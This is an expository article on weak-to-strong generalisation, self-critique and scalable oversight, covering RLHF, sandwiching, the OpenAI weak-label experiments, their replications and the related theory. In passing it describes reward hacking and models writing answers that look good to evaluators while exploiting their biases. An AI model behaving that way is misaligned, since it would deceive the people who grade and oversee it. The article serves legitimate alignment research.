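# Weak-to-strong generalisation and self-critique in the training of AI models

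## Why a supervisor may be weaker than the model it trains

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable AI model learns from the judgements of a less capable supervisor and outperforms it. Self-critique is a model's criticism of its own answer, which the model can use to write a better answer and a person can use to judge the first one. Both are relevant to tasks where the model has to learn from a grader that cannot reliably tell good work from bad.

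A *weak supervisor* is a person or smaller model whose judgements train a more capable model, the *strong student*. A judgement used as a training target is a *weak label*, and some weak labels are wrong. The *ground truth* is the set of correct answers, which experimenters hide from the student and use to measure success.

Machine learning relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model, as Ansh Radhakrishnan observes in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*. People who label photographs for an image classifier, for example, can see what is in them. The way developers build large language models can make the models more capable than their labellers.

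### Pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a neural network processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). The result, a base model, only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplies George W. Bush, but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model that received further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

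*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller and more deliberate set of examples. These may be good answers to questions, from which the model picks up the question-and-answer format, or they may be labels, such as a summary paired with "accurate" or "inaccurate". For an input x with label y, the usual procedure lowers the loss

−log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the label. Nothing in that expression refers to the truth. A wrong label pulls on the parameters in the same way as a right one, and a good deal of what can go wrong with weak supervision is already there in the formula.

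Most requests have no single correct answer to use as a label, so developers turn to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. After a first round of fine-tuning, human raters compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model*, usually a version of the same language model that outputs a single score, learns to predict their choices. In the standard form, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

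P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training sets the scores so that the choices the raters actually made come out as probable as possible. Then comes the reinforcement learning: the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely.

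So r measures what raters tend to pick, which is at best a proxy for what the developers want. The last step strongly optimises the model to score well on r. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without doing the intended task any better.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, so a human judge's weakness matters much less. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that probably plays moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. The rules of Go still determine who won, and that result is enough to train on. Cotra focuses on what she calls fuzzy tasks, such as giving health advice, which have no such signal. Human preferences also remain part of the process. In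 its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

### A judge who cannot tell

A reader's comment under Cotra's essay gives an everyday version of the problem. A business owner who knows roughly what a contract should achieve, but very little law, is putting it together with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Suppose the owner must choose between two drafts. One reads well and covers every point from the last meeting, but a clause on page nine would make the owner liable for a supplier's mistakes. The other is clumsier but sound. The owner would reasonably pick the first, because he doesn't know enough law to see what is wrong with the clause.

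A reward model trained on a thousand such choices would predict what persuades business owners. A language model trained against it would get better at writing persuasive contracts, which overlap with good contracts up to a point. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, describe the danger as solutions that look good to the evaluator but have systematic flaws that exploit the evaluator's biases. The commenter was gloomy about this problem, saying that people have had it for centuries and that an owner who also knew the law would usually still get a much better contract.

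*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters would not be able to judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Asking the model would not solve the problem, because the raters could not reliably judge whether its answers about the code were honest.

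### Teaching and elicitation

A weak supervisor may still succeed because it often does not have to supply the knowledge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models have memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with plenty of outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. Cotra thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was probably "smart enough" to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it continued a prompt roughly as a random internet user would, so users did not get the best advice it could give.

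*Elicitation* means getting a model to use knowledge it already has, whereas teaching means giving it new knowledge. Even an error-prone supervisor may be able to elicit knowledge they lack, because they only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the task requires. Burns and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a model that can generate complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked, and that the labels only need to point to it.

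It is unclear what it means for a neural network to "know" something, so a working test helps. Bowman and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a small-to-moderate intervention makes it perform well, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data or a prompt with a few worked examples. The system is misaligned on that task if it is capable but still performs poorly when someone simply asks. The test is imprecise because "moderate" has no exact threshold, but it gives "know" a meaning that experimenters can use.

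How much of training is elicitation, meaning drawing out abilities the model already has, is debatable. Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team receives at the start of the year and spends the season getting more speed out of, but he expects this picture to hold only for lighter kinds of training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 5% as much computing time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model as on pretraining the underlying model, and the share at leading laboratories has been rising. Where developers devote a large share of computing time to reinforcement learning, some of the final ability is plausibly new, so what the student already knew explains less of it.

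### Two responses to a weak supervisor

One response is to leave the labels as they are and rely on the student to generalise beyond them. This assumes that a pretrained model can learn the pattern behind the correct labels more easily than the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum essay that shares its title with the paper by Burns and colleagues, compares this to studying from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected book would have taught them.

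Burns and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. With enough data, a strong enough student could learn to predict very accurately what the supervisor would say. The forum essay adds that if the method works by drawing out what the model learned in pretraining, the model should perform only about as well as the best examples in the pretraining data, which in many fields come from top human experts.

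The other response is to improve the supervision, which is called *scalable oversight*. The form most relevant here uses written criticism. A *generator* produces an answer, a *critic* writes a critique of what is wrong with it, and a *judge*, human or model, scores answers or chooses between them. A *verifier* is a judge that decides only whether an answer is correct. A *revision* is a new answer that responds to the critique.

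Saunders and colleagues give an example in which the task is to summarise the setting of a text. The text is a rambling tribute to a quiet king who does all the work himself, and it ends by naming him as Steve from the video game Minecraft. The generator answers that the story is set in a medieval kingdom. The critic writes, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The judge decides that the answer has a flaw and that the critique is valid and helpful. The revision then places the medieval kingdom "in the video game Minecraft". One model can fill all of these roles, and Saunders and colleagues trained theirs on all the tasks together. When the same model writes both the answer and the critique, the critique is self-critique.

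A judge who had skimmed the tribute could easily have passed the first summary. With the critique, the judge only has to look for the word "Minecraft". The approach relies on a reported flaw being easier to check than to find, as with a bug in a program. A related quantity, the generation–verification gap, is how much a model's answers improve when its own judgement filters or reweights them. A critique may help the judge give a better label, or it may help the generator give a better answer without any change in the judge.

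Self-critique and weak-to-strong generalisation can easily be combined. In a scheme that Radhakrishnan sketches, a human rater asks a model to criticise two of its own responses, then chooses between them and records how confident the choice is. The reward model learns either from only the confident choices or from all of them with an extra loss term that favours confident predictions. The critiques make the rater's labels more accurate, and the reward model has to generalise correctly despite the remaining errors. Jan Leike proposes much the same combination in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, but would rely on generalisation alone where critiques help little, for example where evaluating an answer is no easier than producing one.

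Leike, a co-author of the 2023 paper, is also wary of that fallback. He writes that trusting the student on a task nobody can evaluate means taking a "leap of faith on generalization". He would still use the method as a check, by training a model with the help of critics and then scoring it with a reward model that generalised from plain human labels.

Researchers have tended to study weak-to-strong generalisation and self-critique separately. Radhakrishnan's explanation is that critiques help a weak supervisor only if it is competent enough to follow instructions, whereas experiments on generalisation are most interesting when the supervisor is much weaker than the student model.

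### Bootstrapping

If the problem is a wide gap between supervisor and student, one remedy is to cross it in small steps. *Bootstrapping* means using a model, or a critic derived from it, to supervise its next version or a stronger model. Burns and colleagues trace the idea to essays that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 and 2019. The argument is that a weak overseer who thinks for a long time can supervise an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then help to supervise one slightly smarter still, and so on.

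Christiano's *Capability amplification*, first posted in 2016, illustrates a single amplification step with a question-answering system, A, that cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks A simpler questions, learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and two kilograms of sugar, and can then answer that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together, the person and A form a slower but better system, A⁺. In the version that OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* describes, the answers from this slow process are used to train a new model to solve such problems directly, and the cycle repeats with harder problems.

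Christiano left open the possibility that amplification has a limit. He defined an obstruction as a dividing line between weaker and stronger systems that no amount of amplification crosses. One of his test cases is writing a textbook on general relativity using a succession of people who have never learned calculus and who each work for one day. No single person would understand the theory, so the understanding would somehow have to be spread across all of them. He called this a hard problem and did not pursue it further.

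He had earlier called this process "bootstrapping" but dropped the word as too broad. People still use it, and it now also covers a simpler procedure, without amplification, in which each model labels data for the next larger one. The risk there is that an uncorrected mistake in one model's labels becomes a training target for the next.

### Sandwiching

Methods for supervising models beyond human ability are hard to test because nobody can mark the results. Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than another. They then see whether the less capable group can get the model to perform as the more capable group would want.

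Bowman and colleagues worked the proposal out in detail. The non-experts understand the task but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. They may prompt or train the model however they like, but they are artificially barred from getting help from the experts, including anything experts have already written. In the medical case, a group of non-clinicians would have to get sound advice out of a language model without opening a medical textbook. The non-experts keep trying until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision. These steps form an inner loop. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can say how often the method fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

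Researchers often relax the design. They may let participants talk to a model without retraining it, or replace the experts with an existing answer key. They can also make participants non-experts artificially, as Bowman and colleagues did by giving them five minutes to answer questions on a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to a newer task, in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language but cannot check the resulting code.

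Sandwiching cannot directly test the case that motivates it, a model better than every available expert. Cotra argues that a method that works across many subjects, and for non-experts at many levels, has no particular reason to stop working just past the top of the human range. This extrapolation is fairly reasonable for small steps. Sandwiching also needs human participants, who are slow and expensive. In 2023 experiments at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues replaced them with a small language model, which produced weak labels for training a much larger one.

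## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Each of the OpenAI experiments involved three fine-tuned models. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on ground-truth labels. They then used the supervisor to label examples it had not been trained on, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. They call that copy's score the *strong ceiling* and treat it as a rough measure of the large model's full capability on the task.

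All of these models came from the GPT-4 family, meaning base models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4 but very different sizes. Pretraining the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in these experiments is a small member of this family, not the model that OpenAI released as GPT-2.

### Making the weak labels

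Burns and colleagues turned 22 public language datasets into yes/no tasks, balanced so that guessing would score 50%. The datasets cover subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. In a typical one, SciQ, each item pairs a science question with one candidate answer, and the model has to judge whether the answer is correct. The researchers split each dataset in half, keeping items about the same question together. The weak supervisor learned from one half and labelled the other.

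These labels are probabilities. If the supervisor puts the chance that an answer is correct at 70%, the student trains on 0.7. Writing q for the supervisor's probability and p for the student's, the loss on one item is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. A student that minimised this loss on every possible item would be a copy of its supervisor, mistakes included. Any improvement over the supervisor therefore depends on the student not fitting the labels perfectly.

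In the chess experiments, the model read the moves of a game up to a certain position and had to give the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 with the move it rated most likely. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward models, in which people had compared pairs of responses. A small reward model predicted which response the person would prefer, and a large one learned from those predictions. They measured how accurately the large model predicted the human choices, but did not use it to train a language model.

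### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, they defined the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of items right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 24 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling model would have a PGR of 1. The PGR can also be negative, if the student does worse than its supervisor, or above 1, if it does better than the ceiling model.

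In the example, a PGR of 0.5 still leaves the student wrong on 28% of items, against 16% for the ceiling model. The ratio is also very sensitive when the supervisor is already close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 80% and a ceiling of 82%, one extra point for the student raises the PGR by 0.5. But the PGR is a convenient target because it is a single number that a program can calculate. Anthropic has since used it to score AI agents in its work on *automated alignment researchers*.

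### Results in three settings

On the language tasks, ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels worked surprisingly well. Burns and colleagues found that the median PGR stayed above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than its supervisor, and was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, which is encouraging for supervising ever larger models.

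In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the large models could already suggest good moves, and training on a much weaker model's moves made them worse at it. PGR does not show this loss because it measures improvement over the supervisor's score, not over the student's own score before fine-tuning.

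Reward modelling gave the poorest results. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even for fairly small differences in compute between the weak and strong models. This is arguably the most important result for actual training, because RLHF uses the reward model to pass human judgement on to the language model. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They left open why results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language tasks. Adding a loss term for confident predictions, training through intermediate-sized models and fine-tuning on unlabelled text each helped in some settings, but not in all.

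The language tasks may have been easy cases. On seven of them, the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. When the examples had correct answers, the largest models came close to their fine-tuned scores on many tasks, so drawing out what they knew took very little. Accuracy dropped when the weak supervisor supplied the answers, which suggests that wrong examples can mislead a model even when it needs only a few.

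### How much the student copies

In practice, student models are trained on limited data for a short time, so they only partly copy their supervisors. Burns and colleagues examined how closely the students copied them.

When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student reward model's accuracy on ground truth often rose at first, then started to fall well before the student had gone through the data once. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises training examples it has seen repeatedly. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors, which carry over to examples it has never seen.

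To measure how much PGR was lost by training to the end, the researchers checked the student against ground truth throughout training and kept the best version. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for reward models and about 15 points on the language tasks. Without ground truth, a developer could stop when the student best matches a held-out set of weak labels. On the language tasks, this left PGR about 10 points lower than choosing the best version using ground truth.

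Another test of copying is how often the student and supervisor give the same answer. A perfect student would agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor only on the 60% of items the supervisor gets right. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must be repeating some of the supervisor's errors. If the 72%-accurate student from the earlier example agrees with the supervisor on 90% of the items the supervisor gets right and 55% of those it gets wrong, the student's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 72%, and its agreement is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 76%. The student is 12 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor but still repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors.

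In the experiments, agreement between student and supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task. The researchers were surprised that larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, because a larger model has more capacity to imitate and the training objective rewarded imitation. They tentatively suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Earlier researchers had noticed something similar in *distillation*, where one model trains on another's predictions. The trained model often fails to match those predictions even when it is large enough to do so.

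Training on weak labels can also improve a model's internal representations by more than its answers suggest. The evidence comes from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. The probe was trained on ground-truth labels, so its accuracy measures how accessible the correct answer is in those activations.

| Procedure | Average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks |
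|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, using ground truth | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe using ground truth | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on ground truth | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the flawed labels thus closed 60% of the gap between probing the base model and fully fine-tuning it on ground truth. The probe's 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than that of the students' own answers, so the students' activations captured the right distinction better than their outputs showed. Since the probe needed correct labels, this approach is no use by itself when nobody has them. Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the flawed labels as a first stage, after which another method would find the right direction in the activations without ground truth.

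### Replications with open models

EleutherAI, a group that researches openly available models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. It used the datasets from the original paper and a few additions, 25 in all. On four of them, the supervisor, student and ceiling model all had near-perfect scores, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

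EleutherAI's results are good evidence that the effect does not depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's models, though the gap between student and supervisor was fairly small. The student had 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor. EleutherAI assumes that compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, which makes this about a 256-fold difference in compute, whereas the original experiments covered differences of up to ten million-fold. EleutherAI also included the confidence term in its loss by default, so its main results do not strictly show the effect of plain fine-tuning. The term probably made little difference at this scale. The loss with the term did better than the plain loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

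EleutherAI then tried several ways to get more out of the same labels, mostly without success:

- It had the trained student relabel the data and trained a fresh copy of the large model on the new labels, then repeated the process. The new copies did not consistently beat the original student.
- It replaced the confidence term with a penalty on uncertain predictions, or trained only on items where the student was still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than the plain loss.
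- It fitted simple probes to the large model's activations using the weak labels. It tried using the probes' predictions directly, training a student on them, and dropping the 10% of examples where probe and supervisor disagreed most. All of these did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes occasionally won on individual datasets.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the large model "knows" about these tasks. If so, wherever a student remained below the strong ceiling, ground-truth fine-tuning must have taught the ceiling model something new, which would make the ceiling a poor measure of what the model already knew. EleutherAI also cautions that its negative results may not apply to larger models, where the confidence term had a much bigger effect in the original experiments.

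Later work has used larger students and a wider range of tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervise a 70-billion-parameter one on mathematics. Before the paper's own improvements, PGR was only 7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 36% on the harder MATH dataset. The paper's scores imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between supervisor and ceiling on GSM8K, so the student gained less than half a point, and slightly different test questions could have changed the PGR considerably. With a pair of DeepSeek models, also before those improvements, PGR was 51% on GSM8K and 66% on MATH. The students had to write out solutions instead of choosing yes or no, so the effect is not confined to classification.

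Very small supervisors still seem to be a problem. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined small models to make better supervisors and used the original procedure as a baseline on ARC, a set of school science questions. When the supervisors were as small as GPT-2 and the students were GPT-2 XL or larger, the supervisors became more accurate but the students did not improve.

Other researchers have tested a wider range of models and tasks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reran the language experiments with larger and newer open models to study how a student's gain relates to its similarity to the supervisor. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used 28 smaller language models to supervise Qwen-7B, and 150 small chemistry models to supervise a larger one that predicts molecular properties. Having so many supervisors made it possible to look for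 features of a model pair that predict the student's error, and one feature correlated strongly with it. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested tasks closer to the original purpose of this research and found the effect on all three.

### Whether the analogy holds for superhuman models

These experiments show that a large model can outperform a small one that labels its data. It is much less clear whether a superhuman model would outperform its human labellers, and Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic.

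A superhuman model may imitate people easily, because language models get a great deal of practice in pretraining at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong. The students, which came from the GPT-4 family, got no similar practice in pretraining at predicting a small model's mistakes.

The researchers tested this worry by making the supervisor easy to imitate. They added the supervisor's verdict to every question, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", and asked the student what it thought. The student could then fit its labels by repeating the verdict. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence term, it was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

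A less extreme experiment used linear classifiers trained on the activations of a mid-sized model. Each supervisor received only some of the activations and the student received all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisors. A second version used correct labels with some flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, and the student was far more accurate than its labels. A third version added random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, which means it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

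This objection therefore looks strong. Its force depends on how well the student can predict the supervisor's errors, and human errors are often very predictable. People share misconceptions, prefer confident writing and overlook the same kinds of bug, and the internet text used to train models contains many examples of each. The finding that larger students copied fewer errors offers limited reassurance, because those students had never learned to predict the errors in question.

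The 2025 forum essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* argues that the trend must eventually reverse. It suggests that a student may have to be much stronger than its supervisor to copy it exactly, just as a game emulator needs a far more powerful computer than the old console it reproduces. The essay adds that a student may also learn to mimic small models if their output was in its pretraining data. This becomes more likely as AI-written text spreads online, and it could make even the model-to-model experiments harder to repeat on newer base models.

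Burns and colleagues' other concern is that the pretraining data already contained human-level answers. It very probably included questions much like those in SciQ and many discussions of ethics and sentiment. If so, the weak labels only had to elicit knowledge that people had already written down. Superhuman knowledge might not appear in the training text this way. For example, a model might develop it through reinforcement learning without ever having seen anyone state it.

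To address this, the researchers turned to image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students used DINO, a family of vision models pretrained on images without labels. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained linear probes on their activations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They tested the probes on another 10,000 images.

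| DINO model | AlexNet supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so weak labels can draw out knowledge that never appeared as answers in a model's pretraining data. This is fair evidence against the claim that the method only retrieves such answers. It does little to address the concern that students will imitate their supervisor's errors, because the students were linear classifiers on fixed DINO activations, which probably gave them few ways to reproduce AlexNet's particular mistakes. People also recognise the categories easily, so DINO's knowledge exceeded AlexNet's but was hardly beyond human understanding.

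The forum essay is sceptical but leaves some room for superhuman results. ChatGPT can usefully answer questions that nobody has asked before, which suggests that the structure of these networks helps them generalise beyond their data. According to the essay, weak-to-strong training would have to rely on these less familiar tendencies to go beyond the human level, and answers learned in pretraining would no longer explain its success.

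Human supervisors would presumably label easy cases well and hard ones badly, or not at all. In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on chess puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones, rated 2000 or above, they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Chess may be an unfavourable case, since large models often did well on language tasks after training only on easy examples. Still, the result shows that accurate labels on easy problems do not guarantee progress on hard ones.

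### Checking the result without ground truth

Even if a student generalised as hoped from human labels, its developers would still need a way to confirm it. They could not use PGR, because measuring both the student's score and the ceiling requires correct answers. Because its own results were uneven across datasets, EleutherAI argues that developers would need a validation set whose answers are more reliable than unaided human judgement, and that weak-to-strong generalisation is therefore not a complete solution to scalable oversight.

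In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that the lack of ground truth is central to why alignment is difficult. Hubinger thought people could still understand what the models of 2025 were doing by reviewing their work directly, so good behaviour in those models was weak evidence about models whose work people cannot review this way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that alignment techniques can be tested reliably only on models weaker than humans, and may stop working beyond that level.

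Burns and colleagues hoped to align the first models able to automate alignment research, then have those models work on aligning more powerful systems. They assumed that these first models would be only moderately superhuman. As an illustration, they suggested that the method might need to bridge a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective compute, which is well within the range of their experiments. This makes it more reasonable to extrapolate from the experiments, provided compute is the right measure of the gap between a person and a model. It may well not be, since the imitation results suggest that the kind of errors the supervisor makes matters at least as much as the size of the gap.

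The plan also depends on people being able to judge the research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many tasks on which people make systematic errors of judgement, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another. Errors in AI-written research would tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to gain confidence that a model has generalised well. People could understand generalisation thoroughly enough to predict it, or improve oversight until they can check the task itself.

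Experiments with existing models could reduce some of the remaining uncertainty. Burns and colleagues proposed having eight- or nine-year-olds label data for the strongest available models, to see whether human errors produce the same results as small models' errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggested testing methods on completed research whose results appeared after a model's training cutoff. The experimenters would know the answers, but the model could not have read them during pretraining.

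## Why a student can outperform its teacher

A theory of weak-to-strong generalisation has to explain why the student doesn't fit its weak labels perfectly. Theorists, who usually call the supervisor the teacher, have proposed several explanations since 2024. Most of their proofs cover simple cases, such as a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, and researchers don't yet know how much carries over to fine-tuning a whole language model.

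### Correcting labels and extending beyond them

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work through an example in which the supervisor is a crude rule for labelling film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It will probably mislabel a rave review of a film about a horrible murder.

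A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring the rest. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of the whole review represents the mislabelled rave much like many other raves that the rule labelled correctly. If the student tends to treat similar reviews alike, it can fit the wrong label only by getting some of the similar reviews wrong too, which raises its training loss. Fitting the majority gives a lower loss, so the student learns to label the rave correctly.

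Lang and colleagues call this *pseudolabel correction*, or label correction for short. Reviews that contain neither word also resemble labelled reviews, so the student can classify them without having trained on them. This is called *coverage expansion*.

The formal version depends on how well the correctly labelled reviews connect to the mislabelled ones. Two reviews are neighbours if one is a plausible paraphrase of the other. Consider the labelled reviews that share a true verdict, and let α be the fraction that the rule gets wrong. The reviews satisfy *expansion* with constant c if every large enough set of correctly labelled reviews has enough mislabelled neighbours: a set that makes up a fraction u of the correct ones must have neighbours making up more than cu of the wrong ones. (The condition has to hold only for sets that some possible student would classify correctly.) If the student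 also fits the weak labels reasonably well,

student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c),

plus a term for reviews where paraphrasing changes the student's answer. Once c exceeds two-thirds, the α term is negative and the bound can fall below the supervisor's own error rate.

Lang and colleagues tested this on the IMDb review dataset with a linear classifier on pretrained sentence embeddings. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

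| True verdict | Rule's error | Student's error, reviews with a weak label | Student's error, reviews without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

For negative reviews, c was about 0.85 and the student disagreed with 12% of the weak labels. Without the paraphrase term, the bound is 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.27), or about 9%, and a tighter version gives 5%. For positive reviews, c was only about 0.50 and the bound was 37%, higher than the rule's own error rate. The student did correct the weak labels for negative reviews, but not for positive ones. A student can therefore correct errors in one part of a task and not another, which an average score would hide.

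The theory is hard to use in advance, because measuring c requires knowing which labels are wrong. Finding the worst-connected set exactly is also computationally intractable, so the researchers searched for it with a heuristic. Still, the theory helps explain why a student in OpenAI's experiments filtered out random errors but kept systematic ones. Random errors are scattered among correctly labelled neighbours, so a student that treats similar examples alike can correct them. When a supervisor mislabels a whole cluster of similar examples, the neighbours are wrong too, and treating them alike reinforces the mistake.

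A follow-up, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), examines which data let a student correct its supervisor's mistakes. It singles out overlap examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can. For example, a review might contain both the word "incredible" and understated praise. A supervisor that looks for that word labels the review correctly, and the student can learn from this example to recognise understated praise in reviews without the word.

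### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take a geometric approach. Suppose the task is to predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. Let t be the true function, w the supervisor's function and s the student's. The distance between any two functions is their average squared difference over the data:

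D(f, g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))².

The student can choose from a set V of functions, and training picks the member of V closest to w. Charikar and colleagues prove that

D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t) − D(s, w).

The last term is the *misfit*, which is how much the student still disagrees with the supervisor after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

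The proof needs two facts about V: it contains the true function t, and it is *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. Start by writing w − t as (w − s) + (s − t) and expanding the square:

D(w, t) = D(s, w) + D(s, t) + 2C,

where C is the average of (t(x) − s(x))(s(x) − w(x)). The inequality follows if C is not negative.

To show this, move a small fraction h of the way from s towards t. By convexity, the new function s + h(t − s) is still in V. It cannot be closer to w than s is, because s is the closest member of V. Its squared distance from w is

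D(s, w) + 2hC + h²D(s, t),

so 2hC + h²D(s, t) must be at least zero. Dividing by h gives 2C + hD(s, t) ≥ 0. As h shrinks to nothing the second term vanishes, which leaves C ≥ 0.

Geometrically, training projects the supervisor's function onto V, and the inequality is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student learns the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, but not the rest. When V is a linear space, such as all linear functions of a frozen network's activations, the inequality becomes an equality, and the student improves on the supervisor by exactly the misfit.

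The proof applies only if the student is the closest member of V to the supervisor, so it does not cover a student that disagrees because it trained badly. When Charikar and colleagues had a more capable model supervise a less capable one, the misfit matched how much accuracy the student lost. If V contains the supervisor's function, the student can copy it exactly, so the misfit is zero and there is no gain. A more capable student therefore helps only if its extra capacity lets it represent the truth and not the supervisor's mistakes.

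The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Besides convexity and a representable target, it requires squared loss and a student that finds the exact minimum over the whole data distribution. A second theorem allows for a target outside V and a finite training set, but gives a looser bound. If the best function in V is a distance ε from the truth, the bound loosens by a term of order √ε. Training on n examples adds terms that shrink like n^(−1/4), so halving them takes sixteen times as much data.

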